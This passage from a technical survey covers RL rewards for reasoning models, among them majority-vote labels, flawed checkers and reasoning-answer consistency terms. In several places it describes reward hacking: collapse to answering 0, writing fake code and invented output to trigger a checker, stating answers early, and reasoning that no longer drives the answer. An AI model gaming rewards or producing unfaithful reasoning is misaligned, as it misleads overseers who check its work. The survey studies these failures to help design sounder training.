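They suggest that a small set lets the policy memorise separate answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had drifted about half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512. Shafayat and colleagues add that learning stops once all samples for each problem agree, which happens quickly in a small set. With 16,384 problems, the policy sees most problems only once in 600 steps. Memorising answers can't raise agreement on problems the policy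 hasn't seen, but better reasoning can, and so can giving the same answer to every problem.

This makes test-time training a relatively safe use of majority votes. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse. For the same reason, success on a small test set is weak evidence that the reward will work on a large training set.

Choosing easier problems helps on larger datasets. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO problems on which the original model's majority was largest, which requires no true answers. Accuracy held up over three passes and roughly matched that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. Large majorities are more likely to be right, and the selection removes questions on which a fallback answer could win with a few votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies a similar idea during training, giving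 positive labels only when agreement meets a strict standard. It also adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

Filtering by agreement can't remove confident mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks popular answers against evidence from an external tool. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards every minority answer, even though one of them may be correct. Without an answer key, a designer could track how many distinct answers remain for each question and stop training if the number drops sharply, but the drop wouldn't show whether any of the lost answers was correct.

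Early stopping is more direct but requires some problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to keep most of the gain.

### Taking the vote from somewhere else

Another group of remedies separates the policy from the votes used to grade it. Shafayat and colleagues collected the original model's majority answers once and used them as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the usual method's. With fixed labels, a policy that always answers 0 earns a reward only on questions labelled 0, but the labels never improve.

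Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of changing the source of the vote. One uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to reword each question. They then grade responses to each wording against the majority answer to the other. The vote on a question's own wording doesn't count, although He and colleagues summarize the method as if it did.

The other method takes the majority vote from a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the policy. At the start of training, the teacher's parameters move 1 percent of the way toward the policy's at each step, and by the end they move 0.01 percent. A policy that begins to answer 0 to every question therefore gains nothing from doing so while the teacher still gives different answers to different questions.

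The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and then on AMC after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the label | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% / 20.9% | 71.2% / 21.1% | 39.2% / 10.5% |
| True answer | 86.6% / 61.8% | 83.6% / 52.9% | 49.4% / 25.9% |
| Policy's own vote | 78.6% / 50.0% | 73.4% / 40.8% | 42.8% / 17.6% |
| Vote on the reworded question | 78.4% / 51.2% | 73.8% / 43.8% | 46.0% / 20.9% |
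| Teacher's vote | 80.6% / 54.4% | 77.8% / 48.5% | 49.8% / 19.7% |
| Teacher's vote on the reworded question | 81.6% / 53.8% | 79.2% / 49.0% | 48.6% / 21.8% |

The teacher helps more consistently than the rewording. Training on reworded questions stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the MATH questions allow more varied rewordings. Rewording can't rule out the hack, because a policy that answers 0 to everything also matches the majority vote on every reworded question.

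Crossing the labels may also matter less than adding the extra questions. After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2 percent on MATH500 with crossed labels and 80.2 percent with both wordings and an ordinary vote for each. For the Llama model, crossing raised the MATH500 score from 48.0 to 50.2 percent but lowered the GSM8K score by about one point.

The evidence for updating the teacher is clearer. On DAPO, the updated teacher's labels became steadily more accurate during training, while a frozen teacher's labels stayed about equally accurate and labels from the policy's own vote fell to almost zero accuracy. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.6 percent on MATH500 with the updated teacher and 78.0 percent with a frozen one. A teacher that follows the policy could still eventually acquire the policy's flaws, so longer runs may not be as stable as these.

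Training with true answers still gave higher scores on MATH500 and AMC in nearly every case. Zhang and colleagues emphasise an exception on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.0 percent when trained with the teacher and 87.2 percent when trained with true answers. But before training, the model had scored only 27.8 percent on GSM8K, despite scoring 72.4 percent on the much harder MATH500. Much of its improvement on GSM8K must therefore have come from something other than better mathematics, such as learning to present answers properly.

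Preparing the model beforehand can also help. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved its accuracy substantially, but not when the fine-tuning examples contained only final solutions.

Researchers still lack a reliable way to tell in advance whether the votes are good enough to train on. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) identifies the lack of a formal account of this as an obstacle to designing better methods. The accuracy of the votes isn't enough to judge by, because wrong votes can do little harm when the wrong answers are scattered.

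### Adding a vote to true answers

None of these experiments added a majority-vote term to a correctness reward, but the arithmetic suggests that doing so would rarely help. Suppose the total reward is $c+wv$, where $c$ is the correctness reward, $v$ is the vote reward, and the weight $w$ is below 1.

If the majority answer is correct, $v$ equals $c$ for every response, so the total is $(1+w)c$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the factor $1+w$, so the vote has no effect. If the majority answer is wrong, the vote rewards only wrong responses. For example, suppose four responses to Henry's question give the answers 40, 40, 35 and 20, and the correct answer is 25. The correctness reward alone would produce no update. With the vote term, each response that answers 40 gets an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, however small the weight is. When every question has a known answer,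 the vote therefore adds no information about correctness and sometimes reinforces a common mistake.

Majority votes could be more useful for questions with no known answer if the training set also includes questions with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest adding labelled data in this way but leave it to future work. The labelled questions should discourage the model from giving the same answer to every question, since an answer of 0 would earn nothing on most of them. This habit spreads because training on some questions affects answers to others, and the same transfer might help suppress it. How many labelled questions this would take is unknown.

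## When errors in the reward cancel out and when they add up

A majority vote only returns the answer the policy already gives most often, so on any single question it adds no information about correctness. Yet training on votes often brings most of the improvement that true answers would bring. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, by Dylan Wilson, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang, lists six published comparisons in which the average was 82 percent. The paper explains that each training step combines many questions into one update, so wrong labels do lasting harm only if their errors push the model in a shared direction. Rewards for confident or fluent text therefore look riskier than votes, because they favor the same qualities on every question.

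### A wrong label among many questions

For each question, the training program computes a *gradient*, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to make the rewarded responses more probable. It adds up the gradients for all the questions in a batch and moves the parameters in the direction of the sum. Since every question shares the same parameters, the policy's answers to one question change mostly because of the other questions' gradients. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 0.4 percent of the change in two Qwen3 models' output on that question.

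In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer and at least one correct response. By a linear estimate, the vote-based update still raised the expected correctness reward on 82 percent of them. Almost all of the gain came from the rest of the batch, which helped about as much as it would have with true labels.

The effect extends to questions outside the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66. Chance differences between samples would account for about a third of those 13 corrections.

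Even when the majority answer is wrong, most responses can also still get the correct reward. Gupta and Joshi note that at the start of one of Zuo and colleagues' runs, 37 percent of the majority answers were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. When wrong answers are scattered, most wrong responses don't match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly get a reward of 0.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

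Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update that true answers would give and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from votes on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the second into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp,\qquad R_\perp=\frac{\lVert E_\perp\rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert}$$

*Shrinkage*, $\beta$, is the fraction of the true-label update that is lost when votes replace the true labels. It acts much like a lower learning rate. *Misdirection*, $R_\perp$, is the size of the part of the vote-based update that is perpendicular to the true-label update, relative to the size of the true-label update. It changes what the model learns.

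As a simplified example, suppose every question pushes the parameters one unit north, and a quarter of the questions have wrong labels that also push them four units sideways. If each sideways push is randomly east or west, the pushes mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. If they all point east, their sum grows as fast as the total push north.

| Questions | Push north | Typical sideways push, random directions | Sideways push, all east |
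|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |

When the errors point in random directions, the update is about 11 degrees from the correct direction for 100 questions and 1 degree for 10,000. The update is 45 degrees off in both cases if the errors share a direction.

The general formula is

$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

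where $B$ is the number of questions and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong majority answer. The typical size of a question's sideways error is $s_e$, and the typical size of its true-label gradient is $s_g$. The last two quantities, $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$, measure how well the errors and the true-label gradients line up across questions, from 0 for no shared direction to 1 for an identical one.

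If $\rho_e$ is 0, misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If $\rho_e$ is positive, misdirection never falls below about $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. On Qwen3-4B-Base, true-label gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 on the others. The errors from votes had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

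Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the true-label gradients begins to dominate at 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. They trained with 256 questions per step. DeepSeek-R1's training used 32, so errors would cancel less completely within each step, though averaging over successive steps could make up for some of this.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which analyzes each question separately, distinguishes errors caused by an unlucky sample from those caused by a policy whose most likely answer is wrong. Taking more samples per question reduces the first kind but makes the second more likely. If a policy gives the correct one of two answers 40 percent of the time, the majority vote is wrong 73 percent of the time with 9 samples and about 95 percent with 65. Adding more questions can cancel errors of this second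 kind.

### Different rewards on the same responses

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same responses. They compared updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Even two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions, so a raw cosine makes every reward look worse than it is. To correct for this, the researchers split the questions into halves and measured three cosines across the halves. $X$ compares votes with true labels, $Y$ compares true labels with true labels, and $Z$ compares votes with votes. The *noise-corrected cosine* is

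$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

It estimates how closely the two updates would agree if the number of questions were unlimited. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the three cosines were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, which gives an estimate of 0.997. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Responses with the wrong reward | Noise-corrected cosine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
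| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 | 0.989 to 1.006 |
| True labels, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 | 0.969 to 1.059 |
| True labels, 20% flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 | 0.249 to 0.323 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 | 0.974 to 0.991 |
| Intuitor (self-certainty) | – | 0.902 | – |
| Intuitor, length controlled | – | 0.969 | 0.955 to 0.971 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.415 | −0.458 to −0.399 |

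The two sets of flipped labels are the clearest comparison because they contain the same share of errors. Random flips shorten the average update to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its length, where $\varepsilon$ is now the chance of a flip, or 60 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 20 percent, without changing its direction. The length rule marks the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct, which turns the update by 73 degrees. With 31 percent of labels flipped this way, the update's cosine with the true-label update is −0.129, so it points slightly away from it.

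For majority votes, the noise-corrected cosine was within about 0.01 of 1 on all five models tested. These figures leave out questions on which every response was right or every response was wrong (92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base), since true labels give no update there. Votes can still produce an update on these questions, and including them raised misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75 for Qwen3-4B-Base. The noise-corrected cosine was then 0.985, still statistically indistinguishable from 1.

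The harm from a reward's errors depends on their size and direction as well as their alignment across questions, so alignment alone doesn't rank the rewards. The learned reward model's errors were more aligned across questions than the length rule's (0.054 against 0.043), yet its update was only 11 degrees off the true-label update. An error shared by every question does little harm if it points in roughly the same direction as the true-label update.

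### Confident, short and fluent text

Intuitor's agreement with true labels depends heavily on the model.

| Model | Intuitor | Intuitor, length controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.902 | 0.969 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.536 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.855 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.883 | 0.756 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, most of the disagreement comes from response length. On the Llama models, controlling for length lowers the agreement, so the preference for confident text must also contribute to the disagreement. The Llama models are the only instruction-tuned ones in the table, so the cause could be the model family or the tuning.

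Wilson and colleagues didn't test a perplexity reward, so what follows about fluency terms is an inference. A reward for low perplexity favours stock phrases, routine steps and repetition whatever the question, so a larger batch should not remove this bias. The reward may still partly favour correct solutions at first, as Intuitor's does, because they are often written with more confidence. This would fit the early gains and later declines that Jin and colleagues saw with confidence rewards on code.

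A preference about length has the same weakness. Reversing a reward reverses its update, so the opposite length preference would have a cosine of +0.415 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Even the better of the two preferences would produce an update about 65 degrees from the intended direction.

The policy's tendency to answer 0 to every question also fits this account. Votes for unrelated wrong answers push the policy in unrelated directions, but once the same answer starts winning on many questions, the errors push it in the same direction and add up.

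### What a small weight changes

Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight reduces the error in the update's direction but doesn't make that error average out. Suppose the auxiliary update is as long as the correctness update before weighting. With a weight of 0.1, an auxiliary update whose cosine with the correctness update is 0.902 turns the combined update about 2 degrees away from the correctness update, and one with a cosine of −0.415 turns it about 5 degrees. With a weight of 1, the angles are about 13 and 57 degrees.

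These angles can grow during training. As the policy learns to solve the questions, the correctness reward produces smaller updates, but the preference for fluent text may stay as strong. If the correctness update shrinks to a tenth of its original length and the fluency update does not shrink, a weight of 0.1 on the fluency term has the same relative effect as a weight of 1 would have had at the start.

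Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because it cancels the weight wherever correctness doesn't vary within a group. Take Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch, with 164 mixed groups and 92 in which all the responses were right or all were wrong. Suppose each mixed group pushes one unit in the correctness direction, and the auxiliary reward pushes at right angles to it in every group, by one unit before weighting. The combined update is then off course by these angles:

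| Auxiliary weight | Mean-centring only | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9° | 33° |
| 0.01 | 0.9° | 30° |

With division, cutting the weight to a tenth barely helps, because the 92 uniform groups still push sideways at full strength. Such groups persist as a model improves. Leng and colleagues found that in the last 20 steps of a run with Qwen3-4B-Base, every response was correct in 16 percent of the mathematics groups.

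Gwak and Ritter added self-certainty to a majority-vote reward with a small weight of 0.1, applied it only to responses that agreed with the majority, and trained on 30 AIME problems. Compared with votes alone, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 25.5 to 27.5 percent for Qwen3-1.7B but fell from 39.6 to 37.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. With random scores in place of self-certainty, the smaller model scored 26.0 percent, close to the result with votes alone, as one would expect if random preferences cancel out. However, the differences are small and the training was brief.

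They also propose a stricter control that shuffles the auxiliary scores among the agreeing responses. This keeps the size of every advantage and removes only the link between the score and the text. If a model trained on shuffled fluency scores did equally well, any improvement would not be due to fluency itself.

### Shared errors in full training runs

Cosines describe single updates, but *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports full training runs with deliberately flawed checkers. The models were trained to add and subtract long decimal numbers. The results are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base after 500 steps.

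| Flaw in the checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors in the reward did little harm, while errors that the policy could learn to trigger did a great deal. How much harm they did depended on the behaviour that came with the trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy mostly put the word in front of ordinary working, but when it was "python", the policy wrote imitation code and made up the output.

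The flaw involving near misses resembles the partial credit in Sahoo's reward. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halves the range of accepted errors. Accuracy was lower than with the full range, especially for the larger model, OLMo3-7B. This is probably because errors on both sides partly offset each other, while errors on one side all push the policy in the same direction, toward either overestimating or underestimating.

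A shared error does its full damage only if the policy can exploit it. When the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, training usually just slowed down, because the policy's responses seldom fell within that range. The exceptions were wide ranges and ranges near 300 tokens, the length its responses already tended towards. A reward that rises with every token removed would probably be easier to exploit, because the policy wouldn't have to hit a target length.

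Random errors aren't always harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent flipped. At that rate, the formula for random flips predicts an update in the right direction at 40 percent of its normal length, so it doesn't explain the collapse.

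*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about wrong labels. In its experiments, according to Gupta and Joshi, using a model's own wrong answers as labels lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10 percent of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. About a sixth of these supposedly wrong labels were actually correct, so the 9.8-point figure probably understates the harm. Fixed labels also repeat the same error each time a question recurs, so the error can accumulate.

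### From single updates to whole runs

Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. In their main comparison, they trained it for 26 steps on the same questions, once with votes and once with true answers. At step 20, the update from votes still retained 98 percent of the true-label update and pointed only 14 degrees away from it. On MATH-500, however, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent after training on votes and to 84.5 percent after training on true answers. The gains in single-response accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers.

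Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap, so errors that fail to cancel within a step are probably not the main cause. A small error component shared between steps may contribute. Over nine steps, the accumulated error grew as the number of steps raised to a power of about 0.59, slightly faster than the 0.54 expected for random directions. For the true-label updates, the exponent was 0.76.

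Nine steps are too few to predict a long run, since majority-vote training can collapse much later. The measurements also use raw gradients, but the optimiser rescales each parameter's update, which could change the overall direction.

Some of the advice from the cancellation argument conflicts with what keeps long runs stable. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied questions and labels from the current policy. At step 20, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes but gave only 63 percent of the true-label update. Yet in longer runs, fixed labels from the original model and small sets of repeated problems made training more stable. Fresh votes seem to give the better update at each step, but errors the policy learns can also change the labels that should correct them.

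## Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

A reward for reasoning-answer consistency checks each response's answer against its reasoning, which a majority vote ignores. Training on correctness alone often leaves answers poorly connected to the reasoning, and adding a consistency term has usually improved the connection without lowering accuracy. Gains in accuracy are less certain. A policy could also pass most of the checks by committing to an answer early or by justifying a guess.

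### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Suppose a policy reasons soundly in 40 percent of its attempts at a four-option question and picks an option at random in the rest. It answers correctly 55 percent of the time, and 27 percent of its correct responses contain faulty reasoning. GRPO gives these responses the same advantage as sound ones, so it reinforces the faulty reasoning too.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, checked 100 correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, gave on each of six benchmarks. The reasoning was faulty in 25 percent of the answers overall and in 64 percent of those on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Training on geometry questions raised accuracy by 12.0 points when the questions were open-ended but only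 5.6 points when they were multiple choice.

Models can also be rewarded for guessing on open-ended questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that correctness rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then verify it, since this earns more reward than giving up and as much as deriving the answer.

A model can also give the right answer while its reasoning points to a different answer. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected about 719,000 responses from four vision-language models at different stages of correctness training. Mismatches between reasoning and answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also found that consistency fell as accuracy rose, and *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that this decline can happen.

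When the reasoning and the answer disagreed in Cao and colleagues' data, the answer was right more often than the reasoning's conclusion. A consistency reward is therefore risky, because a policy can remove a mismatch either by correcting its reasoning or by changing a right answer to fit wrong reasoning.

Their own consistency reward, the score of a small trained classifier, had mixed results. On a set of visual puzzles, it cut a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of mismatches between reasoning and answer from 16.3 to 3.4 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged. On MathVision, a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 15.4 to 11.7 percent, and its mismatch rate rose from 47.0 to 54.8 percent.

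### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A text can support an answer without having influenced it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, therefore measure two properties. For Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), a program cuts the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and computes $p_k$, the probability that the model would then give its original answer:

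$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose one step raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. With natural logarithms, each token before that step adds 0.37 to the sum and each token after it adds nothing. CIR is 0.33 if the step comes 90 percent of the way through the reasoning and 0.04 if it comes 10 percent of the way through.

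To compute Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), a program first deletes the answer from the reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to work out the answer from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks with a correctness reward. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. For one number puzzle, a Llama model's entire reasoning became "reasoning process here", a phrase from the prompt.

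They also trained models to answer directly, without reasoning. The reasoning models were on average 5 points less accurate than the direct ones on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. The model had apparently stopped using its reasoning on tasks that didn't need it, which is not a problem for accuracy but is one for anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer. On the hardest MATH problems, where reasoning helps, correctness training alone raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11 to 56 percent.

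Adding either measure to the correctness reward with a weight of 1.0 generally raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same. Three further runs with CIR at a weight of 0.8 also matched the baseline's final accuracy, though accuracy rose more slowly at first. Neither term helped reliably on tasks the model could almost never solve.

The weight of 1.0 is high enough that a wrong answer with an SR of 1 earns as much as a correct answer with an SR of 0. Neither term is limited to correct answers. Yu and colleagues also worried that the policy would raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, which would give the verifier the question both times. They rescored the responses after removing paraphrases of the question, and SR had still improved.

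A policy could use a similar trick on CIR, keeping $p_k$ low by arguing for wrong answers first and revealing the right one in the last line. The answer would then depend heavily on the reasoning, but the reasoning would be no better. No experiment tested for this, though the trained models did write more concrete steps and calculations, which suggests that the trick wasn't the main source of the gains.

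### Restarting the reasoning partway

Self-Consistency Sampling, the method of Wang and colleagues, tests whether partial reasoning keeps leading to the same choice. In the main setting, a program keeps the first 80 percent of a response, adds slight noise to the image and has the policy finish the response four times. With $N$ for the number of restarts and $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of different answers they produce, the reward is

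$$r_{\text{con}}=c\,\frac{N-|\mathcal{A}|}{N}$$

Four matching answers earn a reward of $0.75c$, and four different ones earn nothing. The program adds this reward to those for correctness and format. The paper's hyperparameter tables give no value for $c$, and the printed algorithm omits $c$ and the division by $N$. Taken literally, the algorithm would give four matching answers a reward of 3, three times the reward for being correct.

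The training data were about 16,000 multiple-choice questions with images, from M3CoT, ScienceQA and Geometry3K. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. RLOO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning algorithms. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Model and algorithm | Without the term | With the term |
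|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RLOO | 57.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, REINFORCE++ | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 63.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, RLOO | 54.7% | 57.9% |
| InternVL3-8B, RLOO | 61.7% | 63.3% |

The 7.7-point gain with RLOO is largely due to a weak baseline, which scored below even supervised fine-tuning. The gain with GRPO depends on tuning. It came from keeping 40 percent of the response and restarting eight times, while the main setting scored 63.2 percent, slightly worse than training without the consistency term. The restarts also lengthened an RLOO run from 12.5 to 17.2 hours.

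After training with the consistency term, 21.2 percent of correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 25.0 percent. The difference is less than two standard errors. The 25.0 percent figure also appears to come from the untrained model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the consistency term from that of correctness training.

The method assumes that sound reasoning leads to one answer and faulty reasoning to several. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption on models that were not being trained. Using five models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, they regenerated the rest of each response from three quarters of the way through. Correct answers always recurred more often than wrong ones, but wrong ones still recurred between 14 and 62 percent of the time. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B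 repeated correct answers 95.5 percent of the time and wrong ones 61.7 percent of the time.

Recurrence separated correct responses from wrong ones on the same question with a ROC-AUC of 0.54 to 0.80. This makes it a noisy signal, but it did better than self-certainty in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. When every response in a group is wrong, rewarding recurrence reinforces the mistake that recurs most reliably.

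A policy can also make its answers recur by stating one early. Suppose it would otherwise choose the right option 60 percent of the time after each restart and split the rest evenly among the other three. Four restarts then produce 2.28 different answers on average, which earns $0.43c$. If the policy instead writes "the answer is B" near the start, the restarts will nearly always repeat B and earn $0.75c$. This can happen without any change in accuracy, and the reasoning after that sentence can be a justification of the guess. Cutting the response before it states an answer would make this harder.

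### A bonus from a slowly updated model

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, reward only correct answers for consistency. A reference model, which starts as a copy of the policy, reads the question $q$ and the policy's reasoning $z$. The program then averages the probabilities that the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to the $m$ tokens of the policy's answer $a$:

$$\ell=\min\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid q,z,a_{<t}),\;0.95\Big)$$

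A correct response gets a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if its $\ell$ is no more than 0.01 below the average for the correct responses in its group. Every ten steps, the reference model's parameters move 0.5 percent of the way toward the policy's.

This is a consistency term because it measures how well the reasoning predicts the policy's own answer. It is also a likelihood term when the policy's answer matches the reference answer word for word. It averages over tokens in the same way as RLPR.

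Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on videos of everyday tasks, with multiple-choice questions about what the person should do next. The last column of the table is the share of responses in which GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning supported the answer.

| Training | Similar videos | New kitchens | New tasks and places | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
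| GRPO without the drift penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus proportional to likelihood | 56.6% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the reference model's own answer is correct | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

In the paper's main comparison, GRPO-CARE scores 6.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO in accuracy on new tasks and 24.5 points higher in consistency. But GRPO-CARE also removes the drift penalty, and that change accounts for most of the accuracy gain and half of the consistency gain. The bonus itself adds 12.4 points of consistency but only 2.1 points of accuracy on new tasks, which is about one standard error with 1,321 questions. On all three test sets, the version with the highest consistency was less accurate than the version with no bonus, so more agreement doesn't necessarily bring more correct answers.

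Because only correct answers get the bonus, a response whose reasoning agrees with a wrong answer earns nothing, but a lucky guess can still be rewarded. Suppose four correct responses have likelihoods of 0.99, 0.97, 0.80 and 0.40, and the first is a guess followed by a confident justification. After capping at 0.95, the average is 0.775, so the first three responses get 1.5 and the last gets 1, which means the guess earns as much as the best reasoning. The cap removes any advantage in going from 0.95 to 0.99, but a policy can reach 0.95 by stating its answer at the end of its reasoning.

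If these four responses are the whole group, the first three get advantages of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73, even though its reasoning may be sound and stop just one step before stating the conclusion.

### Intermediate results that correct solutions share

Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConsensusBench*, reward a response for reaching intermediate results that correct solutions share. For each problem, they collected correct solutions from several strong models, usually five and at least three. GPT-5.2 then extracted the intermediate results that recurred and wrote each in several forms. The training set has 3,870 problems from the DAPO collection, with an average of 7.6 of these results per problem.

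During training, a program searches the response for these results. With $c$ for correctness and $s$ for the share of results found, the reward is either an average or a maximum:

$$R_{\text{avg}}=0.5\,c+0.5\,s\qquad R_{\text{max}}=\max(c,s)$$

A third scheme rewards only $s$ in the first pass through the data and only $c$ afterwards. The table gives accuracy after training with GRPO. The combined test set also includes problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME.

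| Reward | 4B: GSM8K | 4B: MATH-500 | 4B: combined | 8B: GSM8K | 8B: MATH-500 | 8B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 92.1% | 54.4% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 76.0% | 81.7% |
| Average | 92.8% | 59.0% | 84.7% | 84.0% | 73.2% | 85.2% |
| Maximum | 92.6% | 59.2% | 84.5% | 88.1% | 74.4% | 87.6% |
| Results first, then correctness | 83.0% | 62.4% | 78.2% | 88.7% | 76.6% | 89.2% |

4B and 8B refer to Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most scores improved, but the two-stage scheme lowered the smaller model's GSM8K score by 9 points, and two of the schemes lowered the larger model's MATH-500 score. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average reward raised MATH-500 accuracy from 49.2 to 57.8 percent but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 81.3 to 71.4 percent.

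The shared results come from correct solutions by other models, so a policy can't earn credit just by repeating its own mistake. It can still include those results and then answer wrongly. Suppose the shared results for Henry's question are 60 − 15 = 45 and 45 − 20 = 25. A response that includes both and then answers 40 gets an average reward of 0.5, the same as answering 25 with no reasoning. Under the maximum, it gets 1, the same as a complete correct solution, although Yan and colleagues designed the maximum to prioritize the final answer. Under the average, any weight on correctness above 0.5 would give the correct answer without reasoning a higher reward than the wrong answer with both results.

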